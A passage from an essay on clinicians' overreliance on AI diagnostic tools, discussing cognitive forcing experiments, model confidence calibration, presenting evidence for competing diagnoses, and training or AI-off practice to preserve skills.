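Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that people make their own prediction before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the ingredients and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity as an explanation. It was sometimes wrong. The study compared six arrangements:

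- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away
- the same, with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain
- the suggestion and explanation only if the participant clicked a button
- the participant's own decision first, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change the decision
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion and explanation appeared

People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the three forcing designs than with the two that showed everything at once. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better without them. They also trusted the designs that reduced overreliance most less than the others, and rated them worst. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences might therefore reject the safest version.

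The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Specialists may enjoy such work more than the average online participant, at least in their own field, but they also have more cases to review. A 30-second wait before each of 100 slides would take up 50 minutes of a pathologist's working day. The same wait would be negligible for a biologist who spends a week on one list of genes, but she would probably think carefully about the list without it.

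Hospitals also need to know whether a method that reduces overreliance causes clinicians to miss correct advice, as happens when someone never clicks the button to see what the AI suggests. Trials with clinicians should therefore report both effects. In the most relevant trial so far, physicians' final diagnoses of skin diseases were no more accurate when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

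### Confidence and competing diagnoses

Showing the model's confidence is the easiest of these changes to make, because most classifiers already produce a probability. It is useful if the probabilities are well calibrated. About 80 out of 200 predictions with 60 per cent confidence would then be wrong, compared with about 10 out of 200 at 95 per cent. An expert with time to recheck 100 predictions should choose them from the first group, where she would find about 40 errors without interpreting any explanation.

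The expert can't rely on the model's confidence when a patient differs from those the model has seen. A slide classifier that responds to dark stain may be 95 per cent confident about a dark slide from a new hospital and still be wrong. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà whose title states that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data. Confidence therefore works best for difficult cases of a familiar kind, and a validation study must establish which kinds are familiar.

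People also follow wrong predictions that an AI gives with high confidence. In the melanoma experiment, members of the public who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence still became less accurate when the prediction was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues counted showing confidence among the ordinary designs that cognitive forcing was meant to improve on, and cognitive forcing did better. Neither experiment isolated the effect of showing confidence, so it may have helped a little without solving the problem.

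A more ambitious change is for the software to present the evidence for and against several possible answers instead of recommending one. For a patient with a hazy area on a chest X-ray, it could list the evidence on pneumonia, heart failure and a tumour, such as a fever that supports pneumonia or an enlarged heart that supports heart failure. The doctor would then weigh the evidence. Asking someone to rule out an alternative is already a form of cognitive forcing.

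One of Rudin's criticisms of heatmaps gives a further reason to do this. She shows a picture of a dog with heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same. Researchers usually display only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing. A radiologist who saw the same bright patch given as evidence for both pneumonia and heart failure would know that it couldn't help her choose between them.

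The statements in a list of evidence also have to be true of the patient rather than of the model, so the doctor can check the fever and the enlarged heart without knowing what the model computed. But she has three times as many diagnoses to consider, and the right one may not be among them. In the X-ray experiment, where all the statements supported one answer, accurate statements made doctors more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. If every diagnosis came with accurate statements, their effects might cancel out, or the doctor might choose the diagnosis with the longest list. This would have to be tested in a trial.

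### Training and practice without AI

Cinà and colleagues regard training as the best answer to biased or mistaken use of explanations. They argue that many researchers misuse p-values, but that this is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. Training could teach clinicians something, since most participants in the JAMA experiment were unaware of demographic bias in AI. But knowledge may not be enough. Most of the data scientists who worked with explanation charts couldn't accurately say what the scores meant. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research in which forcing doctors to think while making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

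Clinicians can also lose skills they already have. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns that young doctors who rely on AI too early may never acquire those skills. It recommends periodic "AI-off" practice and teaching clinicians how a tool was developed and where it is weak. The working group that made these recommendations has not tested whether they reduce overreliance.

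Doctors who practise without AI on real patients can make mistakes that the AI would have prevented. Suppose that AI assistance raises a department's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. If its doctors read 50 of every 1,000 cases without the AI, they would make two or three more mistakes than if they used it for every case. The department could avoid these extra mistakes by having doctors practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would also show which doctors were losing their skills.

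This kind of practice won't work for a biologist who classifies tumours by 5,000 gene-expression values, because she could never classify them without a model. She could instead practise finding faults in models. Her laboratory could give her a set of classifiers, some of which depend on the sample's batch, let her run whatever checks she liked, and then tell her which ones she had wrongly approved. She would get the feedback she needs to improve, unlike the people who judged skin lesions without learning the right answers.
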